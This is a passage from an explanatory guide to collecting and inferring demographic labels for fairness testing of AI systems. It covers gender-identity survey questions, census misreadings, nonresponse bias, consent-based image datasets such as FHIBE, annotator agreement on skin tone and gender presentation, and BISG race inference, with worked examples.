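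The wording has some weaknesses. The second question uses "Female" and "Male", which are terms for sex, to describe gender. A transgender woman may consider herself both "Female" and "Transgender" but can choose only one, and non-binary people have to write in their answer. The evidence also comes mainly from English-speaking adults in the United States.

The bigger difficulty for a fairness dataset is the privacy risk, which is why FHIBE collected pronouns instead. The second question alone is enough to compare error rates for women and men. But trans men who answered "Male" would then be a small part of a large group, and a tester could easily miss the failure that the Instagram study found in face analysis services. A designer who can't keep answers about sex at birth safe could follow New Zealand's standard for such cases and ask for gender, then whether the person considers themselves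 transgender. This still reveals who is transgender, but people can decide whether to describe themselves that way.

#### Removal from US federal surveys

On 20 January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order ending federal recognition of transgender, non-binary and intersex people. Since then, about 360 federal data collections have dropped at least one question on sexual orientation or gender identity, and 338 of these removals involved gender identity, according to *Hundreds of federal surveys remove questions about sexual orientation and gender identity* by the Williams Institute, a research centre at UCLA's law school.

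At least 60 collections also dropped questions on sexual orientation, although the order did not explicitly require this. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data* (2026) adds that agencies made 300 of the removals through requests for "non-substantive" changes. Only 34 collections went through formal public notice and comment.

The removals affected some of the surveys that had provided evidence for the two-step question. The Census Bureau's former director says in NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* that the bureau took steps to remove gender identity from the crime victimisation survey and the National Health Interview Survey. Pique Newsmagazine's *Census Bureau under Trump seeks permission to delete questions about gender identity* (2025) reports that the bureau also asked in February 2025 to delete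 such questions from the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. In September 2026 the Education Department released its civil rights survey of schools without any data on non-binary students or bullying over gender identity, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey* (2026).

Agencies made these changes to comply with the order, so the removals are not evidence that people misunderstood the questions. A company or university can still use the two-step wording, but it will have a harder time checking whether its sample resembles the national population because there will be fewer recent figures to compare it with.

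### A misread question in England and Wales

The 2021 census of England and Wales asked a compulsory question on sex, then a voluntary one for people aged 16 and over: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" Anyone who answered "no" could write in their gender.

About 262,000 people, or 0.5% of those aged 16 and over, answered "no". Of these, 118,000 did not write in a gender. The share answering "no" was highest in Newham and Brent, two London boroughs where many residents have a main language other than English. It was also higher among people who spoke English less well.

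The sociologist Michael Biggs argued in *Gender Identity in the 2021 Census of England and Wales* (2024) that many of these people had misunderstood the question. It is easy to misunderstand because the reader has to compare two unfamiliar phrases. A cisgender person who takes it to mean "Are you transgender?" will answer "no" and be counted as transgender. The ONS concluded in its review that the pattern was consistent with some people misreading the question but did not prove it. In September 2024, at the ONS's request, the UK's statistics regulator withdrew the figures' accreditation. They are now "official statistics in development", which means users should treat them with caution.

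When a group is small, even a low error rate among everyone else can greatly inflate its count. Suppose 0.3% of people are transgender and all of them answer correctly, while 0.2% of everyone else mistakenly chooses the answer that marks them as transgender. About 40% of the people counted as transgender would then be cisgender. If the mistakes are more common among people with limited English, they will also distort comparisons between places and ethnic groups.

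When the ONS tested the question before the census, about 90% of people found it acceptable and only about 1% skipped it. But these figures measure willingness to answer, and people can be willing to answer a question they have misunderstood. A better test would have been to interview people with limited English and ask them to explain their answers.

### Answers that change over time

People also answer the same question differently at different times, even when they understand it. In *America's Churning Races*, Liebler, Porter and colleagues (2017) linked the 2000 and 2010 US census records of 162 million people. The recorded race or Hispanic origin differed for 9.8 million of them, about 6%.

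The share of people whose answer changed between 2000 and 2010 varied greatly between groups. Among people recorded in 2000 as non-Hispanic and of a single race, the answer changed for 3% of white people, 6% of Black people and 9% of Asian people. Of those recorded as Hispanic in 2000, 13% were no longer recorded that way in 2010. Changes of race were especially common among Hispanic people, American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people who had given more than one race. Many of these changes cancelled out because some people joined a group as others left it, so much of the movement is not visible in the published totals.

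Not all of this reflects a change of identity. One person usually fills in the census form for a whole household, so a mother may have answered for her son in 2000 and the son for himself in 2010. The 2010 form also included a note that Hispanic origins are not races, which may have led some people to choose a different answer. A person with a white parent and an American Indian parent, for example, can truthfully give several answers and may choose a different one each time.

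A label copied from an old record may differ from the answer the person would give today. A dataset should therefore store the date of each answer, and a designer who asks again should keep the old answer alongside the new one. Similarly, FHIBE's participants could submit photographs taken as early as 2011, and they reported every detail except ancestry, including age and pronouns, separately for each picture. Someone who has changed pronouns can give the right ones for each photograph.

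### People who don't answer

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. That is still a lot of people, so chance error is a smaller problem than the risk, also present in New York's hiring audits, that the members who answer differ from the rest.

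Suppose a job site has 10,000 Black members and 10,000 white members, and recruiters contact 20% of the Black members and 30% of the white members. The true gap is 10 percentage points. The table shows the gap the site would measure under four patterns of response, if everyone who answers tells the truth.

| Who answers the race question | Contact rate, Black respondents | Contact rate, white respondents | Measured gap (points) |
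|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of everyone | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 |
| 3% of Black members and 8% of white members | 20.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 |
| 8% of members whom recruiters contacted and 4% of the others | 33.3% | 46.2% | 12.8 |
| 6% of white members, 6% of contacted Black members and 4% of other Black members | 27.3% | 30.0% | 2.7 |

In the second row, white members are far more likely to answer, but the measured gap is still correct because, within each group, members whom recruiters contacted are as likely to answer as those they ignored. In the last row, Black members whom recruiters ignored are slightly less likely to answer than those they contacted, perhaps because they use the site less. Of the 2,000 Black members whom recruiters contacted, 120 answer, and of the 8,000 they ignored, 320 answer. The measured contact rate is therefore 120 ÷ 440 = 27.3%, and most of the gap disappears.

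LinkedIn tried to correct for this with propensity scores, which use what the company knows about each person to estimate how likely they are to answer. The analyst gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't answer. For example, if 4% of one kind of member answers, each respondent of that kind counts as 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 people.

The company doesn't know the race of people who didn't answer, so it can't tell how response rates differ by race. In the last row of the table, it would know only that 300 of the 5,000 contacted members answered (6%) and 740 of the 15,000 others did (4.9%). If it weighted respondents by these rates, it would estimate contact rates of 23.6% for Black members and 26.1% for white members. That 2.5-point gap is in the right direction but only a quarter of the true size.

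LinkedIn had a similar result. Its corrected estimates showed the right direction of bias, but Osoba and colleagues found the size of the bias difficult to calibrate, and the size matters when a company is deciding how to fix it. LinkedIn would also have had to recalibrate the weights for every AI system it tested. It rejected the method and now combines the survey answers with estimates from BISG.

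Another approach is to ask fewer people and try harder to reach them. If a share *r* of a group answers and a share *p* of those respondents had the outcome, the true rate for the whole group must lie between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

If 6% of a group answers and 30% of respondents had the outcome, the true rate for the group could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the nonrespondents had it, to 96%, if all of them did. If 90% answers, the range is 27% to 37%, apart from sampling error. To raise the response rate, a company could pick a few thousand members at random, pay them for their time and send reminders. It is unlikely to reach 90%, but even 60% would leave a much narrower range than 6%.

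### Datasets made with consent

Some AI researchers avoid missing answers by recruiting people who agree in advance to describe themselves, though these participants are still volunteers. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's first Casual Conversations dataset, which consists of videos of paid participants in five US cities. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to seven countries.

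| | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Where | Five US cities | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the US, Vietnam | 81 countries and areas |
| Self-reported | Age, gender | Age, gender, disability, language and three other attributes | Age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone and most other details |
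| Who labels skin tone | Annotators | Annotators | The person |

The first version offered "Male", "Female" and "Other", and only 0.1% of participants, about three people, chose "Other", which is too few to estimate an error rate. That version also used "N/A" both for people who preferred not to say and for answers removed during data cleaning, so a tester can't count refusals. In the second version, every self-report question was optional and participants could withdraw their data at any time.

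#### Recruitment, pay and false submissions

Sony recruited FHIBE's participants through data suppliers. It screened ten suppliers, tried out six and selected four, three of which delivered the images. All project materials were in English, and participants had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. The language requirement reduces the risk of the misreading seen in the English and Welsh census, but it excludes most people in many of the countries FHIBE covers. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) that are home to more than a quarter of Americans.

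Suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and median pay for the people photographed was 12 times that. Suppliers offered more to groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. This gave people a reason to lie about their age or where they lived, or to submit someone else's photograph.

The FHIBE team removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because it suspected that someone other than the person pictured had submitted them. The removed images were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, so the checks shrank some of the groups that the extra pay was meant to enlarge. The team then searched the web for pictures of 400 randomly chosen people from the remaining 2,017. It found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) and removed those people too. If the rate was the same among the people it didn't check, more than 50 doubtful cases would remain. Some of these may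 be genuine, since people also post their own photographs online.

Staff could check a label such as hairstyle against the picture, but not age, pronouns or ancestry. They looked for systematic errors in these answers and otherwise accepted them as given. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, say that no reliability tests were possible for these fields. This seems too pessimistic, because Sony could have asked a few hundred participants the same questions a month later, as the General Social Survey did with its own respondents after two years. A repeat test wouldn't catch someone who gave the same false answer twice, but it would reveal careless answers and confusing questions.

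#### Cost, scale and natural settings

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and published 10,318 of them. It rejected thousands for poor quality or faulty consent and copyright forms. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was about $74 per published image, or $383 per person pictured, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

At that price, a consent-based dataset as large as FairFace, which has 108,501 images from the web, would cost about $8 million. Some costs are fixed, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still be too high for most research groups.

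Participants in FHIBE can withdraw their consent at any time and keep their pay. Sony then has to publish a new version without their pictures and tell every user to delete the old one. It has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible. Testers should therefore record which version they used, because a small change in a system's score may come from a change in the pictures.

Consent-based images also tend to be less varied. The Casual Conversations videos mostly show people indoors, facing the camera. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* compares datasets using the Vendi score, which is higher when the images are more varied. The first Casual Conversations dataset scored 29, the second 42, and FHIBE 70. Three datasets of images collected without the subjects' consent scored between 86 and 151.

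FHIBE did better than the other two partly because participants could submit old photographs from their daily lives, which also made false submissions harder to detect. Its subjects still tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the frame. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports that, on many tasks, AI models performed better on FHIBE than on images from the web. A company that tests a street camera only on FHIBE may therefore underestimate how often it will fail on people who are far away, partly hidden or looking elsewhere.

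## Having annotators label what they see

FHIBE could collect self-reported labels because it recruited its participants. Most image datasets reuse existing photographs, so annotators who don't know the people in them have to label the attributes they perceive. These labels can be the right ones for testing how a recruiter or a camera responds to appearance, but a tester needs to know what question the annotators answered and how often they disagreed.

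Few datasets come with this information. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the procedure in detail, examined disagreement or uncertainty, and reported how many people had each skin tone.

### Finding the people to label

An annotation procedure can leave some people unlabelled. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happened in Open Images, Google's collection of about nine million pictures. An image classifier suggested labels such as "person" or "woman", and annotators confirmed or rejected them. Other annotators then drew boxes around whatever matched the most specific confirmed labels. For one picture these were "woman" and "suit", so annotators drew a box around the woman but not the men beside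 her.

The team then asked annotators to draw a box around every person in 100,000 of the pictures before labelling anyone's gender or age. About 30% of the pictures gained boxes. The new annotations are called More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP).

Detection software can also miss people. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) used an object detector to find the people in PHASE, a labelled sample of captioned web images. If a detector misses dark-skinned people more often, the finished dataset will contain too few of them, and those it includes will be easier to detect. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of failure in a different detector, using Meta's benchmark of 50,000 people in 32,000 images. Under a lenient standard for matching boxes, the detector missed 1.6% of people with the lightest skin tone and 3.5% of those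 with the darkest. To keep such errors out of the benchmark, Meta's team had used captions and human annotators to choose the people in it.

### Wording the question

MIAP annotators were asked to label "perceived gender presentation" and warned not to rely on a single feature, since a person wearing jewellery, for example, may still look predominantly masculine. The example pictures included women with short hair. Annotators who couldn't decide between two age groups had to choose the older one, so that borderline cases would be labelled consistently.

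Annotators also need a way to say that they can't tell. MIAP's annotators chose "unknown" for the gender presentation of 40% of people, compared with 11% in FACET and at most 1.3% in PHASE. Much of the difference probably comes from the pictures, since PHASE left out anyone who took up fewer than 5,000 pixels, while MIAP includes everyone visible, even people whose faces are hidden. The public version of MIAP also gives "unknown" gender presentation to everyone labelled "young", as a precaution against anyone using the labels to build a gender classifier. Dropping the "unknown" group therefore removes everyone labelled "young", along with the people annotators couldn't judge, who probably include many of the hardest to detect.

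A label such as "Unknown" should have only one meaning. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) labelled people in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, as "Male", "Female" or "Unsure". They used "Unsure" both for unclear pictures and for people with diverse gender expression. The label was most common in pictures of births (58.2%), which show newborn babies, and was also common for scuba divers (16.5%), whose suits and masks hide them.

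The designer also has to decide how much of the picture to show. PHASE's annotators saw only a crop of the person when judging age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, so that a background such as a kitchen or a football pitch wouldn't influence them. But a crop hides clues about the lighting, which annotators need for judging skin tone. In the Monk scale study described below, annotators saw both the crop and the whole picture.

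### The choices in four datasets

| | MIAP (Open Images) | ImageNet people | PHASE | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | Male, female, unsure | Man, woman, unsure | More stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, outside the gender binary, unknown |
| Skin tone | None | Light, medium, dark | Six Fitzpatrick types | Ten Monk tones |
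| Race or ethnicity | None | None | FairFace's seven groups and "Other" | None |
| Unit | Person | Whole picture | Person | Person |
| Public labels | Yes | No | Yes, including each annotator's answer | Yes, including how often annotators chose each skin tone |

MIAP uses "predominantly feminine" instead of "female" to acknowledge that presentation is complex. It leaves out "non-binary" because nobody can see gender identity in a picture. FACET is also meant to label presentation, because guessing gender from a picture can harm people who are misgendered, but it includes an option for attributes outside the gender binary. Annotators chose that option for only 95 people. It is a reasonable category for appearance, but FACET's summary statistics call the group "non-binary", which is a claim about identity that the annotators couldn't check.

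Yang and colleagues started with the attributes in US anti-discrimination law, such as race, religion, disability and age, and kept the three they considered visible: colour, gender and age. They treat skin colour as a substitute for race because it is easier to see. FACET leaves out race for a similar reason, and because being assigned the wrong race can distress people, but it warns users not to treat skin tone as a proxy for race. PHASE includes both skin tone and ethnicity in the hope that using two attributes related to race would reduce the effect of subjective judgements.

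The ImageNet labels apply to whole pictures. A photograph of a dark-skinned woman with a light-skinned girl would get the labels "Dark", "Light", "Female", "Adult" and "Child". These don't show whether the child or the adult has dark skin, so they can't be used in a test that combines age and skin tone.

Yang and colleagues decided not to publish labels for individual pictures because a wrong label could distress the person shown. Instead, they planned a website that would return a balanced selection of pictures. They acknowledge that testers can't calculate error rates by group without the labels.

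It also protects privacy less than it might seem to. To stop users from working out the labels of missing pictures, the site would withhold 10% of the smaller group too. Suppose a category has 80 pictures of men and 20 of women. The balanced selection would contain 18 of each, leaving out 62 pictures of men and two of women. Anyone who noticed that a picture was missing could guess that its label was "Male" and be right 97% of the time.

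### Choosing and training annotators

FACET's annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. Before starting, they labelled a practice set and had to match the researchers' answers closely enough to pass.

For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues mixed in test questions and scored each worker's answers as

score = labels in both the worker's answer and the correct answer ÷ labels in either.

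A worker who mistook the girl in the example above for an adult would leave out "Child" and score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The team discarded everything from workers who averaged less than 0.5.

Such tests catch people who click at random. But when the question is how someone looks, the "correct" answer is the researchers' own perception, so the test also removes people who see things differently. FACET's pass rates varied by region, so its final pool of annotators was less balanced than its creators had intended and may have lost some of the variety they had recruited for. A designer can reduce this risk by testing annotators only on clear cases.

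### Measuring agreement

Annotators who label photographs as "feminine" or "masculine" sometimes agree by chance, so raw agreement can be misleading. Fleiss's kappa, which Khan and Fu used to compare classifiers, corrects for this.

| Photograph | "Feminine" | "Masculine" | Pairs of annotators who agree | The person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | Woman |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | Man |
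| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | Man |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | Woman |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | Non-binary |

Of the 15 pairs, 11 agree, so the observed agreement *P* is 0.733. Nine of the 15 labels are "feminine" and six are "masculine", so two labels picked at random would match with probability *Pₑ* = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Then

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *Pₑ*) = (0.733 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.44.

The annotators achieved 44% of the possible improvement over chance.

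The calculation doesn't use the people's own answers in the last column, so kappa would still be 0.44 if all five had answered differently. The majority label fits the person's own answer in only three of the five photographs, and for photograph 2 the annotators all chose a label that contradicts it.

In PHASE, three workers labelled each person, with these results for the training images:

| Attribute | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Kappa |
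|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 99.6% | 0.89 |
| Skin tone, two groups | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.59 |
| Age | 48.8% | 97.2% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 50.9% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 27.1% | 86.3% | 0.24 |

Kappa for skin tone, split into two groups, is only 0.59, even though all three workers agreed on 80% of people. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and workers would often agree by chance because about 80% of the people in PHASE have lighter skin.

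The table also shows why a dataset should keep every annotator's answer. For ethnicity, 39% of people got a two-to-one vote. If PHASE contained only the majority label, their labels would look as certain as the unanimous ones. Because Garcia and colleagues published the individual answers, a tester can check whether a disparity remains among people on whom all three workers agreed. Where no two workers agreed, the label in the majority file is "disagreement".

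Nearly three-quarters of the workers were from the United States, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that this could explain why agreement on ethnicity was relatively high for such a subjective attribute. They published the workers' age, gender, nationality and skin tone, without names, so others can look for effects of the workers' backgrounds on the labels.

### Labelling skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale began with four types, and types V and VI came later to cover darker skin. Its definitions range from "burns easily, never tans" to "never burns, tans profusely". Annotators can't see this in a photograph, so they usually match the skin to a set of colours. In one study of an ethnically diverse group, the original definitions fitted only 42% of participants.

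The sociologist Ellis Monk gave the Monk scale ten shades, to add variety without overburdening annotators. An older chart has 36, and annotators may struggle to tell neighbouring shades apart.

Barrett and colleagues found four papers that used racial terms as labels for skin tone, including one whose categories were "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". With these labels, researchers can't tell whether a camera's errors vary with skin tone or with some other feature associated with race.

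#### The Monk scale study

Schumann and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use the Monk scale consistently. They compiled 1,515 pictures of 19 people with skin tones from across the scale, photographed in good and bad light. Monk approved the correct shade for each person, which gave the team a standard for judging annotators.

Ten photographers, five in India and five in the United States, labelled a well-lit picture of each person and, about a week later, a poorly lit one. Trained crowd annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines then labelled the full set, with five people from each country judging every picture. For each group, the team compared the median label with Monk's.

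| Annotators | Median within one shade of Monk's label | Average distance from Monk's label |
|---|---|---|
| Photographers in India | 88.9% | 0.78 shades |
| Photographers in the United States | 83.4% | 0.84 shades |
| Crowd annotators, all five countries | 94.7% | 0.78 shades |

Trained crowd annotators can apparently replace experts for this task. Their median came from many more labels than the experts' did, so the table doesn't show that they are better. "Within one shade" is also a generous standard, since it accepts up to three of the ten shades. Monk's judgement is a good test of whether people use his scale as he intended, but it isn't a measurement of anyone's skin.

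Within each country, the crowd annotators were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation between 0.86 and 0.94. This statistic is roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than from the annotators. It can't be compared directly with PHASE's kappa of 0.24 for skin tone, because kappa, as used there, counts neighbouring skin types as complete disagreement, while the intraclass correlation counts them as a small difference.

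#### How many annotators

Three annotators per picture is common. For the Monk scale, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten, two from each of five regions, although five may be enough for well-lit pictures. They estimated this with the Spearman-Brown formula. If one annotator's labels have reliability *r*, the average of *k* annotators has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.6, for example, three annotators reach 0.82 and ten reach 0.94. As with majority votes, the gain depends on annotators making independent errors, which is why the recommendation specifies the annotators' regions as well as their number.

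Annotation can be expensive. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on crowd annotation, which also covered 86,809 faces from Open Images. A team with less money could start with a few annotators per picture and add more only for pictures that are poorly lit or that the annotators disagree on.

#### Instruments, pixels and lighting

A colour measurement avoids human judgement. The most common one in computer vision is the individual typology angle (ITA),

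ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) ÷ *b*\*) × 180 ÷ π,

where *L*\* is lightness and *b*\* runs from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. When researchers measure skin under controlled conditions, the angle correlates with the amount of melanin, the main skin pigment. An instrument placed against the skin can supply its own light, but it needs the person to be present, so it can't help with photographs from the web.

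The formula also works on the pixels of a photograph, but the result then depends on the lighting as well as the skin. Suppose a patch of cheek has *L*\* = 65 and *b*\* = 15, which gives an angle of 45°. If a darker exposure lowers *L*\* to 57 and leaves *b*\* unchanged, the angle falls to 25°, although the skin is the same.

Schumann and colleagues also tried matching the average pixel colour to the nearest Monk shade. The software that selected the skin pixels included some of the background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. Selecting a patch of skin by hand didn't make the results accurate either. Human annotators coped much better with lighting, and the crowd's average distance from Monk's label was 0.78 shades for both well-lit and poorly lit pictures.

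FACET handles uncertainty about skin tone by keeping a range of shades for each person. Three annotators each choose at least two neighbouring shades, and the dataset records how often they chose each one. They also label the lighting on the person, so a tester can check whether an apparent skin tone disparity persists among well-lit people.

### How an annotator's background changes the label

The Monk scale study has the clearest evidence that annotators' location affects their labels. Photographers in India mostly gave one person, Subject 14, a shade between 3 and 5, while those in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7. This is weak evidence on its own, because the team compared the two countries on 36 pictures and found three significant differences, when about two would be expected by chance. But there were also significant differences between countries in the much larger crowd study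 and in the labels for the Open Images faces.

These differences appeared even though annotators within each country agreed closely. A team that hires all its annotators in one country could therefore find high agreement and still produce labels that annotators elsewhere would dispute. If a product is for one region, Schumann and colleagues suggest hiring annotators there, though they acknowledge that this needs more study.

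The evidence that annotators' own skin tone affects their labels is weaker. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest shade that could fit each picture, and to do the same for themselves. Annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect on their labels, but 78% of them were white and few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Schumann and colleagues cite research in which people's political views affected how they perceived the skin tone of biracial candidates.

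Barrett and colleagues also found that the task affects annotators' answers. Annotators generally marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light than when it ran from light to dark. They agreed more on portraits than on close-ups of skin conditions. Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators may use clues about race from a visible face to judge skin tone. If so, the higher agreement on portraits partly reflects shared assumptions about race, and the labels may be a worse measure of skin tone.

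### Comparing observers with self-report

US death certificates show how often observers record a different race from the one people report. A funeral director usually fills in the race, ideally after asking the family. Arias, Heron and Hakes (2016), in *The validity of race and Hispanic-origin reporting on death certificates*, report that the records for 1999 to 2011 were highly accurate for white and Black people but misclassified about 3% of Hispanic people, 3% of Asian or Pacific Islander people, and 40% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. According to Keep It Sacred's *How mortality data fails Native Americans*, the study compared certificates with people's own answers in earlier surveys, and most of the misclassified American Indians were recorded as white.

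*Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, a study of deaths at work in North Carolina, helps explain this. Conversations with funeral directors suggested that they record someone as American Indian only if there is an obvious sign of tribal membership. Otherwise they may go by skin colour, hair, clothing or tattoos, and may record an American Indian with a Spanish-sounding surname as Hispanic and white.

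The error rate also depends on which people the researcher starts with. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* compares the race recorded on 1993 certificates with the race reported by next of kin. Among people recorded as "American Indian" on the certificate, relatives gave a different race for only 8.8%. Observers may therefore miss many American Indians but be mostly right about those they do identify, although the two studies used different years and standards.

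The same research found that the cause of death can influence the label. People who died of cirrhosis, a liver disease often associated with alcohol, were more likely to be recorded as American Indian, and murder victims were more likely to be recorded as Black. As with race recorded after an arrest, the outcome affected which group people were placed in. Annotators should therefore label people without seeing the outcome, such as a loan decision or a medical diagnosis.

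Hospital records have a similar pattern of errors. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* gives these figures for mothers in Florida:

| Group | Members whom the records identified correctly | People recorded in the group who belonged to it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.8% | 95.7% |
| White | 90.7% | 89.6% |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 85.4% |
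| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 25.2% |

The records listed more American Indian mothers as Asian or Pacific Islander (30.3%) than as American Indian. Hospital records can combine patients' answers with staff impressions and clerical errors, so observers may not have caused all of these mistakes.

Researchers can sometimes correct such labels with better records. *Improving quality of mortality estimates among non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native people* (2026) describes linking deaths in 2020 to the patient register of the Indian Health Service, a federal agency. The method finds people whose death certificates gave another race, but only if they had registered with the service.

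None of the four image datasets provides a comparable accuracy figure for gender, because their creators had no self-reports from the people pictured. PHASE's kappa of 0.89 shows only that annotators usually agreed on "man" or "woman". They couldn't have labelled a non-binary person correctly with those options.

A designer could measure annotators' accuracy by having them label a sample from a dataset with self-reported gender, such as Casual Conversations, without showing them the self-reports. The sample should include enough transgender and non-binary people to report accuracy for them separately. If they make up 1% of a sample and annotators mislabel half of them but nobody else, the overall accuracy is still 99.5%.

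## Inferring labels from names, addresses and images

Software can turn names and addresses into race probabilities very cheaply, whereas annotators need something to look at and must be paid for every person they label. A bank with five million customers, for example, may have no photographs of them, but it has their names and addresses. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) report in *Imputing Race* that citations of the three main papers on BISG, the best-known method, more than tripled between 2020 and 2024.

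### How BISG combines a surname with an address

BISG uses US census figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and on how each racial group is spread across the country. It counts Hispanic people as one of the groups.

Let *r* be a person's race, *s* their surname and *g* the place where they live. The rules of probability give

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*, *s*) ÷ P(*g* | *s*).

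The middle term, P(*g* | *r*, *s*), is the difficult one. To calculate it, an analyst would need to know, for example, what share of Black people called Johnson live in each postcode, and the census tables don't contain this. BISG replaces it with P(*g* | *r*), the share of all Black people who live there. This is correct if surname and place are independent within each racial group. The last term is the same for every group, so the analyst can ignore it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

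P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. A woman with this surname lives in an area that holds 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its White population. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.5 × 0.0003 = 0.00015 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for White, so the probability that she is Black is 0.00015 ÷ (0.00015 + 0.00005) = 75%.

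Counting people gives the same answer. If 20,000 people have the surname, 10,000 of them are Black and 10,000 are White. The area is home to 0.03% of the Black group, which is three people, and 0.01% of the White group, which is one person, so three of the four residents with the surname are Black.

The area may still be mostly White. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White people, the area has 12,000 Black and 20,000 White residents, so only 37.5% of them are Black. The address still raises the probability that the person is Black from 50% to 75%, because Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in this area. An analyst who multiplied the surname figure by the area's racial make-up would get 37.5%, which is wrong because it counts the larger White population twice, once in the surname figure and again in the area's make-up.

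### When surname and address are related

People of the same race but with different surnames often live in different places, particularly when a racial category covers several nationalities. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are White and half are Asian, and nearly all the Asian people with it are of Korean descent. If an area holds 0.04% of the country's Asian population and 0.01% of its White population, BISG gives someone there with this surname an 80% probability of being Asian. But if most of the area's Asian residents are of Indian descent, the area might hold only 0.005% of the Asian people with this surname. The correct probability would then be 0.00005 ÷ (0.00005 + 0.0001), or 33%.

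Researchers have usually checked the independence assumption only indirectly, by showing that BISG is reasonably accurate on people whose race they know. This test can't separate errors caused by the assumption from errors caused by census tables that don't fit the people being tested. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) isolates the assumption by calculating the probabilities from the same labelled records it uses for testing. The tables then fit perfectly, so any systematic error must come from treating surname and place as independent.

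An organisation that has some self-reports can also adjust BISG to its own population. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* describes how analysts did this for a national health plan, using a regression to convert standard BISG probabilities into probabilities for the plan's members. The adjusted figures matched the racial make-up of the members who had reported their race. Because the adjustment relies on those reports, it can be biased if members who report their race differ from those who don't.

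### First names and uncertain census counts

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each group's product by one more term, P(first name | race). If the woman in the example has a first name that is twice as common among Black people as among White people, her odds of being Black double from 3:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. The method assumes that first name, surname and place are independent within each group. That assumption is doubtful for the children of immigrants, whose parents may choose a first name from the same language as the surname.

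Standard BISG also treats census counts as exact. If the census recorded no Asian residents in a small area, P(place | Asian) is zero, and BISG assigns everyone there a zero probability of being Asian, even someone named Nguyen. In 2022 Imai, Olivella and Rosenman published a fully Bayesian version that treats the counts as uncertain estimates. They also added surnames from the voter files of six southern states, where voters report their own race, which greatly reduced the number of people whose surname had no match.

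Adding more inputs doesn't always make inference more accurate. When LinkedIn compared several versions of an inference method with its members' survey answers, Osoba and colleagues found that adding first names made no meaningful difference. Using names without addresses gave slightly better results overall but worse results for smaller groups, many of which are concentrated in particular places.

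### Individual labels and group totals

Suppose 1,000 customers have the surname and area in the first example. If the probabilities are right, about 750 of them are Black. Adding up the probabilities gives that total but doesn't identify which customers are Black. Giving each customer the most likely label marks all 1,000 as Black, and about 250 of those labels are wrong.

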